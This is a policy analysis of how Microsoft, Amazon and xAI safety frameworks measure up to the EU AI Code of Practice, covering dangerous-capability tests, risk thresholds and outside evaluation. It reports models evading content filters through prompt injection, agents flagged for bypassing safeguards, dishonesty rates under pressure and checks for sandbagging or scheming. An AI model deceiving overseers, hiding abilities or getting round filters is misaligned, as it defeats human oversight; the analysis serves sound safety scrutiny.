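The WMDP scores barely changed between the two models, while the score on ProtocolQA rose by 14 percentage points and the score on BioLP-bench more than doubled. A developer that looked only at WMDP would have missed most of the change. The VCT result is more striking because Nova Premier scored higher than expert virologists, who average 22.1% even with internet access. The July evaluation did not include that test. Answering questions about laboratory problems falls far short of guiding a beginner to a working weapon, so the score doesn't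 invalidate Amazon's conclusion, but one would want this kind of evidence before reaching it.

To test for cyber risks, Krishna and colleagues gave Nova Premier 40 hacking challenges and measured the share it solved in a single response. Nova Premier scored higher than Nova Pro on security knowledge but solved no more of the challenges. Amazon's security staff also tried to get it to write malware that would evade detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software.

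Amazon's evaluation mixed its test of the model's capabilities with its test of the safeguards. In one challenge, content filters stopped the model before it could produce the final attack. In some cryptographic puzzles, the model planned the attack correctly but left out the last steps, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to "alignment-driven behavior rather than a gap in technical knowledge". The security staff reported that the model had "capable guardrails". These findings describe the safeguards, but they don't show what an attacker could do after removing the filters or retraining the model not to withhold steps, which is what a maximal capability evaluation is supposed to find out. An attacker could also try each challenge more than once.

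The safeguards were not especially strong either. In a biology test by an outside firm, the model directly answered 44 questions that experts had said it should definitely refuse.

For automated AI research, the team used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended engineering tasks. In one task, the model had to repair another model with deliberately corrupted components. It worked out much of the hidden architecture from error messages but submitted a solution that crashed. In another, it rebuilt a model from a short list of permitted operations and got it running, but did not improve on the original. These results fit the verdict well because Amazon's threshold for this risk is full automation of frontier AI development. METR reviewed the results and thought more elicitation was unlikely to change the conclusion.

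The team also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed, while other AI models judged whether they used tools unsafely or bypassed safeguards. The judges flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. Krishna and colleagues attributed the increase to the newer model's more complex interactions, and found on review that nothing had crossed a critical threshold. But even a high rate of flagged agents would not show that a model was close to automating AI research. The simulations measured something close to the Code's loss-of-control risk, for which Amazon's framework has no threshold.

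### From test scores to an estimate of harm

Test results do not show how much harm to expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model would add 0.2 successful attacks a year (10 × 0.02), or one every five years. To estimate the expected harm, a developer would combine that figure with the damage from each attack. An uplift study can help estimate the rise from 1% to 3%, but the developer needs other evidence for the number of groups and the size of the damage.

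Measure 3.3 of the Code requires risk modelling, which traces how a model could lead to harm and builds on the scenarios from Commitment 2. Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the harm's probability and severity. Samwald and colleagues allow signatories to express this estimate as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, as a pair of ratings such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as a single rating such as "moderate".

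Microsoft comes closest to estimating risk as the Code requires, but is still some way off. It rates each dangerous capability as a low, medium, high or critical risk, which looks like the Code's simplest format. But it defines those ratings by what the model can do. For example, a model is high risk if it meaningfully helps someone with a general science education to develop and deliver a known CBRN threat, regardless of how many such people there are. Microsoft does assess severity and likelihood when choosing which risks to add to its list, and it considers social and institutional factors before deciding on a rating. It partly meets Measure 3.4. It also partly meets Measure 3.3, because it refers to threat models for each capability but doesn't describe how it makes them.

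Amazon determines whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The evaluation of Nova Premier takes the same approach. It reports many scores but does not estimate the chance that someone will use the model to cause a disaster. Amazon does not meet Measure 3.4. Its promise to work with governments and experts on threat modelling covers only a small part of Measure 3.3.

xAI has a few of the ingredients. It defines catastrophic misuse by numbers of deaths and dollars of damage, which gives it a scale of severity, and it concludes that its models do not "substantially increase the likelihood" of nuclear or radiological misuse. Its five critical steps for biological and chemical weapons are a proper piece of risk modelling, so it partly meets Measure 3.3. But one conclusion about one type of weapon is not a commitment to estimate every risk, and xAI does not meet Measure 3.4.

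The Code accepts risk estimates in words as well as numbers. A developer that wrote "unlikely, but catastrophic" and gave its reasons would at least have made a judgement that others could dispute. The companies could fairly object to numerical estimates, because nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack and a precise-looking number might mislead. Microsoft calls risk assessment a young science and prefers qualitative thresholds for that reason, but it also argues that countries will need assessments that go beyond model capabilities to set sensible risk thresholds.

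### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 Microsoft dropped the 10^26 trigger. It now screens any model that falls under the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York, so it would screen the hypothetical model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It also screens models it fine-tunes with more than a third of the original model's compute. The risk models it now builds for each capability include the severity and likelihood of each scenario, which covers much of Measure 3.4.

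Two problems remain in Microsoft's framework. A model still gets the deeper assessment only if it shows "frontier capabilities", and Microsoft has removed the footnote that defined them. Microsoft has also stopped requiring that assessment to be repeated every six months, and now requires a new one whenever a deployed model's risk changes materially. This follows industry practice, according to the change log, and is close to the Code's approach, but it relies on someone noticing that the risk has changed.

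xAI's interim framework of December 2025, written to comply with California's law, kept the two broad risk categories. The June 2026 version goes much further. In it, xAI commits to all the steps of Commitment 3, often in the Code's own words, including estimating the probability and severity of harm, and promises a full assessment at least once a year. However, outsiders have less to check these commitments against, because the sections on individual risks no longer name VCT, WMDP or the other benchmarks, and refer only to "a set of benchmarks" or to ones that xAI "may utilize".

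Amazon's January 2026 evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite used the same framework as before, with harder tests. Krishna and colleagues added VCT and had the model attack realistic practice networks, first alone, then with extra information, and then with a human helping. An uplift study with nearly 800 participants found that the model was below Amazon's CBRN threshold overall but meaningfully improved the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack. The benchmarks in Amazon's suite are mostly about biology and chemistry, so they could easily have missed this. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring, but it didn't publish the size of the improvement or how much the new filters reduced it.

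## Criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable

After testing a model and estimating its risks, a developer has to decide whether they are low enough to proceed. Commitment 4 of the Code requires signatories to set out in advance how they will decide, and then to act on the result. Microsoft and Amazon had most of the basic structure for this by February 2025. xAI had two numerical limits that are easy to understand, but neither applies to a model's capabilities, which are the Code's starting point.

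### Tiers, rules and margins

The Code's main tool is the systemic risk tier, a measurable level of capability. For cyber offence, a developer might set one tier for models that can explain known attacks, a second for models that can carry out simple attacks on their own, and a third for models that can break into well-defended networks. Tests show which tier a model has reached, and the developer's framework describes the safeguards each tier requires. A model can reach a dangerous tier and still be acceptable if its safeguards are good enough.

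Under Measure 4.1, Samwald and colleagues require the following for each risk a signatory has identified:

- tiers defined by capabilities, to which the signatory may add propensities, risk estimates or other metrics;
- a way to measure them;
- at least one tier that the model has not reached, so that there is still a warning line ahead of it;
- a rule for deciding whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable;
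- a justification of why following that rule keeps the risks acceptable;
- a safety margin, in case the model improves, the tests were weak or the safeguards fail.

A signatory may use criteria other than tiers where tiers don't suit the risk, but not for the four specified risks. Those four include loss of control and manipulation, which need tiers even if the risks are hard to measure.

Measure 1.1 adds forecasts of when the company will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. Measure 4.2 makes the decision binding, so a signatory can go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

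| What the Code requires | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers defined by capabilities | Met on paper for its three risks | Met on paper for its three risks | Not met |
| Measurable tiers | Partly met | Partly met | Not met; its limits are measurable but are not tiers |
| A tier not yet reached | Met on paper for its three risks | Met on paper for its three risks | Not met |
| Rule for each risk | Met on paper for its three risks | Met on paper for its three risks | Partly met |
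| Rule for overall risk | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Justification of the rule | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Safety margin | Partly met | Not met | Not met |
| Forecasts | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Going ahead only if risks are acceptable | Met on paper for development and release | Partly met, for release | Partly met, for release and with exceptions |

### Microsoft's four levels

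Microsoft has four risk levels for each of its three capabilities:

| Level | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | Advanced autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Refuses, or gives only public information | Helps gather public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Does a few basic tasks, such as coding jobs that take a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives a PhD-level expert some help in developing a known threat | Automates parts of simple attacks, such as phishing, for a low-skilled attacker | Does a few hours' work but needs a person to fix complex errors |
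| High | Meaningfully helps an expert with a novel threat, or someone with a general science education with a known one | Meaningfully helps a low-to-medium-skilled attacker carry out highly destructive attacks | Does several days' work and fixes its own errors, or does most coding at expert level |
| Critical | Meaningfully helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major flaws, or a well-resourced expert defeat hardened targets | Fully automates AI research at a fraction of the human cost |

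Microsoft may deploy a model rated low or medium risk with its ordinary safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards, after which Microsoft rates it again. Senior executives approve the release only if the new rating is low or medium for every capability.

This works best for weapons and cyberattacks, where a model that reliably refuses to help is less dangerous than one that doesn't. It is harder to see how it works for autonomy. If a model can do several days' work alone, Microsoft could lower its rating to medium by making it less capable, but customers would dislike that. Microsoft could also restrict the model's tools or monitor it closely, and its risk assessment does consider such measures. But the autonomy scale covers only what the model can do, so it's unclear how much monitoring would turn a "high" into a "medium".

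Microsoft's justification is also incomplete. The company describes what a model could do at each risk level, which makes it fairly obvious why critical is worse than medium. But it doesn't argue that medium is safe enough, even though a medium-risk model gives some help to an expert developing a chemical or biological weapon.

### Amazon's single thresholds

Amazon sets one threshold for each risk. For CBRN, a model crosses it by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. For cyberattacks, the model must enable someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of the subject to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. For AI research, the model must be able to fully automate the development of frontier models.

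Amazon's thresholds for weapons and AI research are high, roughly level with Microsoft's "critical". If a model meaningfully helped a PhD biologist create a novel pathogen but was no use to a beginner, Microsoft would rate it "high" and require more safeguards. The same model would fall below Amazon's threshold, which concerns non-experts. A model that enabled a beginner to build a weapon one time in five might also fall below it, because the threshold requires that a non-expert can do so "reliably".

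A single threshold satisfies the Code as long as no model has crossed it, but it gives less warning than a scale with several levels. Amazon strengthened the filters on Nova 2.0 Lite even though the model was below the CBRN threshold, but its framework did not require this early response.

### xAI's two limits

In its 2025 framework, xAI sets two "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on xAI's internal biology and chemistry test. It must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that pressures models to lie. xAI planned to add limits for other benchmarks.

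These are the most measurable criteria in the three frameworks. But the first measures safeguards, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge and one that has it but also has a good filter can both score 0%. Only a tier defined by capability would distinguish them.

xAI does measure capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a short report on that model's tests and safeguards, gives Grok 4 a score of 60% on the virology test VCT, nearly three times the average of human experts, and 47% on BioLP-bench, where they average 38.4%. xAI calls biology its area of highest concern and explains that it added filters because of these abilities. This is close to how a tier is supposed to work, with a dangerous capability triggering a stronger safeguard. xAI just never states which score makes a filter necessary, or which score would make a filter insufficient.

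xAI also has something like a tier for cyberattacks. It relies on its basic policy of refusing criminal requests because its models scored below a human professional in outside tests. It doesn't commit to a specific response if a model reaches a professional's level.

MASK measures a propensity, the tendency to lie. The Code allows propensities to supplement capability tiers but not to replace them. Honesty under pressure probably affects whether people can control a model, though how much is disputed. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That seems a little harsh, because a model that lies to its overseers is harder to correct. But a model could answer every test question honestly and still resist being shut down. The 50% limit is also lenient for any measure of honesty.

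### What the model cards report

The next table gives the MASK results from xAI's card for Grok 4, its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's catalogue for cloud customers.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below xAI's 50% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
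| Grok 4 Fast | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Only with reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Yes |

xAI published the card for Grok Code Fast 1 on 26 August 2025, six days after the framework, with a dishonesty rate well above the limit. It explained that the model is for coding and that it did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that the limit applies to deployment with no exception for particular uses, and this is correct.

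xAI's explanation has some force, because it ran MASK without the software that the model normally works in, so the score may not show how honest the model is when it writes code. But xAI reported no other measure of honesty for the model. In the same card, xAI also notes that people can use the model for general chat, which is why it ran most of the Grok 4 tests on it. And a coding agent can edit files and run programs, so one would think its honesty matters at least as much as a chatbot's.

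It is harder to tell whether xAI met its limit on restricted questions. xAI reported no result for that test in its August cards. For Grok 4.1, it reports that the input filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions and no restricted chemistry questions. If the limit covers the same kinds of questions, Grok 4.1 met it, because the model could answer only the questions the filter missed and may have refused some of those.

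xAI sets no limit for most of its other safety measurements. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out malicious tasks using tools, Grok 4.1 complied with 14% of the requests when it reasoned first. The rate in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is 30%. The two versions of the test may differ, but even if the increase is real, no criterion in xAI's framework would make it a reason to delay a release.

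### Should thresholds have numbers?

Developers commonly defined thresholds by capability well before the Code. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that every policy in its original August 2024 comparison used capability thresholds. The Code also requires tiers to be "measurable", and it is debatable whether "meaningful uplift" qualifies.

Microsoft's preference for qualitative thresholds is reasonable while the science is immature, because such thresholds are flexible across models and contexts. Benchmarks go out of date quickly, and developers can train models to score well on them without making the models more capable in practice. A precise number can also give false confidence. For example, xAI's limit on the MASK benchmark is precise, but it is doubtful how much meeting it shows about the risk of loss of control.

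An outsider can't tell when a model has crossed a qualitative threshold. Grok 4, for example, outscores expert virologists on questions about laboratory work. One reader might say that it meaningfully helps a science graduate with a known threat, which makes its risk high before safeguards on Microsoft's CBRN scale. Another might reply that answering questions falls far short of growing and delivering a pathogen, which makes the risk medium. Both are applying the definition in good faith, but only the high rating would require Microsoft to add safeguards. A company with an upcoming launch therefore has a reason to prefer the medium rating.

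xAI's breach shows the advantage of numbers. Anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and conclude that xAI had exceeded its own limit, and a blogger promptly did. An equally clear breach of Microsoft's or Amazon's thresholds would be very hard to spot from outside.

A company could combine the two approaches by keeping "meaningful uplift" as the definition and adding a test for it, for example that beginners with the model complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless stand-in task as beginners without it. Amazon already does part of this. It describes how a controlled trial can measure uplift, but doesn't say how much uplift is "material". The Code also lets signatories revise their frameworks, so a company could later change a badly chosen number.

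### How big should a safety margin be?

Suppose xAI asks a model 200 restricted questions and it answers 8. The model passes because 4% is below the 5% limit. But the 200 questions are only a sample of those that people might ask, and the model might have failed on a different sample.

A confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. With Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, the upper end of the interval is

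(p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate (0.04), n is the number of questions (200) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is about 7.7%, and the lower end is about 2.0%. The model's true answer rate could easily be above the limit.

A simple margin would require the upper end of the interval to stay below 5%. To meet it, the model could answer no more than three of 200 questions. xAI could also ask more questions. If the model answered 80 out of 2,000, which is still 4%, the upper end would be just under 5%.

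Grok 4.1 is a real case of this problem. With reasoning, it had a dishonesty rate of 49% on a test with 1,000 questions. If xAI used all of them, the confidence interval runs from about 46% to 52%, so the model would have failed with even this small allowance for chance.

Sampling error is the easiest uncertainty to calculate but probably not the most important. Samwald and colleagues also want the margin to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that the refusal results in its earlier model cards covered only English prompts, although the test set had six languages. It had reported that Grok 4 answered almost none of the harmful requests. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% with reasoning and 5% without. The figures aren't directly comparable,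 and this test is separate from the one with the 1-in-20 limit, but xAI should still set a margin that allows for other errors of this kind.

A margin should also allow for safeguards failing more often under attack. xAI's filter missed 3% of restricted biology questions when people asked them directly, but 20% when they used prompt injection (text written to trick the filter). For chemistry, the miss rate rose from zero to 12%. The model may still refuse questions that the filter misses, but xAI's criterion doesn't specify whether the limit applies under attack.

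An attacker can also keep trying. If each rewording of a question had a separate 4% chance of getting an answer, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 56% of the time (1 − 0.96²⁰). In practice the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and the company might notice and block the account, but a low average answer rate is still weaker protection than it looks.

xAI doesn't mention a margin in its 2025 framework, and neither does Amazon. Microsoft has a heading that includes the words "safety buffer", but the paragraph under it never explains what the buffer is. It commits the company to rating a model again once safeguards are in place. Microsoft also attaches any doubts about a test's validity to the results and tries to match an attacker's resources, which deals with some of the uncertainties in the Code. "Partly met" is a generous verdict for this.

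### Overall risk and forecasts

The Code requires a judgement on a model's overall risk because several risks that are tolerable separately may not be tolerable together. For example, a model rated medium for both cyberattacks and autonomy could automate parts of a phishing campaign and work on them for hours without supervision, so the combined risk may be higher than medium. None of the three companies has a rule for such combinations. Microsoft comes closest, because its executives must be satisfied that a model's benefits outweigh "any residual risk", but it doesn't explain how they should weigh the risks together.

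None of them publishes forecasts either. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, such as a hypothetical 50% chance by the end of 2026 and 90% by the end of 2028. It must also explain its assumptions, and it may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies.

A forecast should give a company enough time to prepare. If a company expects to reach a tier in nine months but needs a year to build the safeguards for it, it needs to start now and will probably have to delay a release. Microsoft writes only that its tracked capabilities could emerge in the "short-to-medium term". xAI mentions surveying its employees for their projections, which could inform a forecast, but it has no tiers to forecast.

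Amazon seems to have forecasts of some kind, since its security appendix describes developing stronger protections for "the timeframes expected" for capabilities at its thresholds. Those expectations may be rough, but writing them down with reasons would meet much of this part of the Code.

### When does a company have to stop?

Microsoft makes the broadest promise. If it identifies a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until adequate safeguards exist. Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient, and the promise doesn't mention the company's own use of the model, but it covers most of Measure 4.2.

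Amazon promises not to deploy a model that has crossed a threshold, but it doesn't commit to stop training the model or using it internally. This is narrower than its Seoul promise, which also covered development.

The gap matters most for automated AI research. A model that could replace Amazon's researchers would be useful to Amazon even without a public release, and it could speed up the development of more dangerous models inside the company. Amazon's leaders would probably know about such a model, because the company tests models during training and uses its framework to "guide" development, but the framework would not require them to stop using it.

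xAI's limits also apply only to deployment, and xAI leaves itself a way around them. It considers it "conceivable" that, for some releases, the expected benefits could outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. Its example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that it gives only to trusted parties because it would help defenders more than attackers. That could be a good decision, and one could even defend it under the Code, because restricting access and strengthening defences both reduce risk. But xAI's wording isn't limited to cases like this, and would allow any sufficiently large benefit to justify a release. Microsoft weighs benefits too, but only for a model that has already come down to low or medium.

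### The 2026 versions

In February 2026, Microsoft kept its four levels and its promise to pause. It still has no forecasts, no rule for overall risk and no description of its safety buffer. The two risks it added, loss of control and harmful manipulation, lack the tiers that the Code requires.

Amazon was still using its 2025 thresholds in January 2026. xAI changed the most. Its interim framework of December 2025 repeated both limits, and xAI still planned to add others, but the June 2026 version removed both. xAI now promises to review "risk tiers" for each type of risk, include a safety margin and judge the overall risk, and it will develop, release or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. The section on acceptance no longer has the clause about benefits. The rule for going ahead is stronger than in the 2025 text and close to the Code's wording.

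But xAI doesn't publish the tiers, the size of the margin or the method for judging overall risk, and it gives no forecasts. The unredacted framework that signatories give the AI Office may contain all of these. The public could compare Grok Code Fast 1's published score with a published limit, but it can no longer do this for new Grok models. *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which xAI published under its newer name, SpaceXAI, still include an honesty test called "MASK-Rectified", but the June framework sets no score that a model has to achieve on it.

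## Independent external evaluation

A company can complete all the steps described so far, from listing its risks to accepting them, without any outside check. The Code requires signatories to have outsiders test a model before release, unless an exception applies, and to let other outsiders test it afterwards. In 2025, Amazon and Microsoft promised some outside testing, but neither they nor xAI promised that the testers would be independent or that researchers could examine a released model without its safeguards.

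### The rule and its exceptions

Appendix 3.5 requires both the developer's own staff and "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test a model. Samwald and colleagues apply this requirement to each systemic risk. A signatory therefore needs outside tests for all four specified risks, though one evaluator could cover several.

Evaluators must understand the risk they are assessing, have experience in testing models and keep information secure. If they need to see trade secrets, they must agree to protect them. In return, the signatory gives them the access, information, time and computing power that the Code prescribes for testing teams in general. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without their permission. Otherwise it could see which weaknesses they were testing for and patch them before the evaluation was finished.

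A signatory can go without outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted model, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must have started the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must also count the lack of outside tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, so a model that only just passed the company's own tests might need more safeguards.

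### Who counts as independent?

The Code's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free from the signatory's control when reaching conclusions and making recommendations, including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

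Payment from the developer doesn't by itself disqualify a red-teaming contractor, because the Code calls for signatories to provide evaluators with resources, including adequate budgets. The contractor's independence depends on how much it needs the money and who controls its findings. A firm with twenty clients and a contract that protects its conclusions would count as independent, but a firm that earns most of its income from one developer would not, however honest its staff, nor would a firm whose client could rewrite its conclusions. The Code doesn't specify what share of income makes a firm too dependent on one client, so there will be borderline cases.

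A government institute qualifies as independent more easily, since taxpayers fund it and the developer can't replace its managers. It could still fail to qualify if it relied on the developer for staff or computing power. It would also need the right expertise, which is a separate requirement.

A corporate partner is the hardest case. A large cloud company that sells a start-up's model to its own customers may not depend on the start-up at all (the start-up could well depend on it), but it makes money if the model goes on sale. This is a conflict of interest, whereas the definition is mostly about dependence. The wording on conflict-of-interest policies should probably exclude such a partner, but a lawyer could argue otherwise.

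### Testing after release

Measure 3.5, on monitoring released models, contains a second duty. A signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market, with regard to the risk in question;
- that version's chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chains of thought.

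The last of these is the most demanding. Outsiders can already test many released models as ordinary customers, but refusals prevent them from measuring a model's full capabilities. The signatory can provide access online, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights. It must also publish its criteria for selecting applicants.

The EU Code's safety and security chapter also protects evaluators. A signatory may use their results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and may not train its models on their tests without express permission. It may not retaliate against evaluators for their testing or for what they publish, whether through legal action or technical means such as closing their accounts. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat.

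Evaluators must also follow the signatory's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the signatory can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. Six weeks is enough time to fix many filters but probably not to retrain a model, so signatories could rely on this exception quite often.

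### What the frameworks promised

| What the Code requires | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Independence of the testers | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Adequate access and time for outside testers | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Access for evaluators after release | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| No retaliation and limited delay to publication | Not met | Partly met, for security flaws | Not met |

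Microsoft involves "qualified and expert external actors" in its evaluations "as appropriate", if they meet its security standards. This covers two of the Code's three qualifications for external evaluators, expertise and security. But Microsoft decides when to involve them, whereas the Code expects signatories to involve them by default and to justify any exception.

Amazon's commitments are firmer. Red-teaming vendors test its models, and it works with specialised firms and academics on risks that require particular expertise. However, the framework does not commit Amazon to outside testing of every model for every risk, and the vendors may not be independent. Security researchers can report flaws through Amazon's bug bounties and vulnerability disclosure programmes, but Amazon doesn't promise them a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

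xAI cites third-party tests of its models' hacking skills, but it doesn't promise that third parties will test its next model. It also writes that it "may" give vetted outside red teams "unredacted versions" of what it publishes, which would give them documents but not access to a model.

Another passage in xAI's framework comes closer to Measure 3.5. xAI "may selectively allow" its models to answer dangerous requests from highly trusted users, such as outside safety auditors. This is roughly the access the Code describes, but the framework doesn't oblige xAI to grant it.

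### Who tested Nova Premier?

Amazon used more external evaluation than its framework required. Krishna and colleagues name two outside reviewers of Nova Premier, Nemesys Insights for CBRN and METR for automated AI research.

Nemesys selected 120 questions, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering an agent, and left out any that appeared word for word in the public WMDP benchmark. Three experts scored each answer without seeing one another's scores or other identifying information. The model refused 17% of the questions, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the remaining 78 directly, including the 44 dangerous ones mentioned earlier. Its direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

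Nemesys concluded that Nova Premier routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. It based this on what Krishna and colleagues call a "limited exploratory analysis". The questions did not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

METR received full transcripts of six research tasks and logs from the simulations in which copies of the model worked together. It rescored the submissions and found that each either didn't work or performed materially worse than the reference solution. It saw no sabotage or strategic deception in the simulations. But Amazon's content filters were running during those trials, so METR recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off, to check whether the model was hiding abilities.

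This work was useful but only partly matches Appendix 3.5, under which outsiders "conduct" evaluations. METR reviewed tests that Amazon had run. Nemesys chose its own questions, but Krishna and colleagues describe Amazon's general method as sharing prompts and outputs with the reviewers, which is less than open access to the model. For cyber offence, Amazon relied on its internal security teams. Krishna and colleagues give no details of the reviewers' contracts or payment, so it is unclear whether the reviewers meet the Code's definition of independence.

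Krishna and colleagues write that the external reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release. But the findings they attribute to the reviewers are narrower, one on biological threats and the other on automated research. They don't report that either reviewer assessed the model for cyberattacks or manipulation. However, outsiders produced two of the most useful findings in the evaluation, the 44 dangerous answers and the problem with the filters.

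### What xAI discloses about its testers

xAI's Grok 4 model card mentions outside cyber testing but doesn't name the tester, describe the access or give a score. It gives detailed results for xAI's own tests, so readers can check those more easily than the outside testing.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes tests of an early version of the model by outside evaluators. They checked which requests it would refuse, with a focus on catastrophic risk, and audited it for deception and scheming. These are sensible subjects for outside tests, and the audit bears directly on loss of control. But xAI again doesn't name the evaluators or report what they found.

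More recently, in a post about Grok 4.6, xAI named LatchBio as one of the third-party evaluators that complement its own tests before and after release. Naming the evaluator at least lets outsiders ask about its expertise and commercial ties.

xAI's June 2026 framework still lacks a commitment to independent external evaluation, although it otherwise follows Commitment 3 closely. xAI adopted the Code's wording on monitoring released models but left out the paragraph on access for evaluators.

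### The exemption for similarly safe models

Appendix 2 matters most to developers behind the frontier, who may release many models that add little risk. For each systemic risk, a signatory compares its new model with a "safe reference model". If the model qualifies, the signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. It still has to identify the risks, run its own tests and explain to the AI Office why the exemption applies.

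A reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must have reached the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with acceptable results and a Model Report delivered to the AI Office. Second, the signatory must have enough visibility into the model's design, behaviour and safeguards. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

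Under the visibility condition, a small developer can't simply point to a rival's more capable closed model, because it doesn't know enough about how that model works. Samwald and colleagues assume that a company has enough visibility into its own models, and into other models if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A well-documented model that anyone can download might qualify, but a newcomer without an older model of its own may have nothing to compare with.

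The new model then has to pass its own tests:

- the signatory foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks;
- no known difference between the models, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, would foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

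The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. It must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

If a reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers that it is dangerous, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment that it skipped. This rule lets the newer model stay on sale during that time, but the signatory's other duties would still apply if the discovery suggested that the newer model was dangerous too.

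### Could Grok 4 or Nova Premier serve as a reference?

Grok 4 launched one day before the cutoff, at least in the United States. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) places the launch event on Wednesday 9 July. However, the date condition depends on when the model reached the EU market, and the evidence on that is less clear. In its card of 20 August, xAI describes Grok 4 as "now available to our customers, including in the EU", without saying since when. Grok 4 meets the condition if European customers had access from the first day, but if they got it even two days later, xAI would need a full assessment under the Code before using it as a reference.

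Krishna and colleagues don't give a launch date for Nova Premier, so it is unclear from their evaluation whether the model reached the EU market in time. If it did, Amazon could use it as a reference despite the gaps in its outside testing. Amazon could not have used the older Nova Pro as a reference for Nova Premier's biological risk, because Nova Premier scored more than twice as high on BioLP-bench.

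The date condition doesn't require any earlier safety assessment. A week after the launch, Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had published no system card. Grok 4 could therefore have become a reference before the public saw any safety results. The condition on reasonable grounds offers some protection, but it depends on someone finding a problem.

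Grok 4.20 shows how the benchmark condition might work. xAI doesn't claim the exemption for it, but xAI published scores for both models before safeguards:

| Risk | Benchmark | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 | No higher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | VCT | 55% | 54% | Yes |
| CBRN | CloningScenarios (genetic cloning problems) | 45% | 67% | No |
| CBRN | FigQA (reading figures in biology papers) | 29% | 66% | No |
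| Cyber offence | Cybench | 43% | 53% | No |
| Harmful manipulation | MakeMeSay (tricking another model into saying a codeword) | 13% | 8% | Yes |

Grok 4.20 would need outside evaluators for CBRN and cyber offence. xAI calls its biology and chemistry results "broadly similar" to Grok 4's and attributes the main gain to training on images. xAI chose FigQA because understanding scientific papers is one of the skills involved in making a bioweapon, which weakens any argument that better figure reading adds little risk. For manipulation, the model passes the test in the table, but xAI describes MakeMeSay as "a particularly simple manipulation benchmark", so it may not be state of the art, which the exemption requires.

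The reference score is also uncertain. Grok 4 scores 55% on VCT in this card, but in the 2025 card xAI gave 60% for the version it sells to developers and 71% for the consumer version. The settings may differ. A new model scoring 65% would pass against the 71% figure and fail against the other two. The Code compares single versions of models, so a developer has to choose one version and ought to test both models in the same way.

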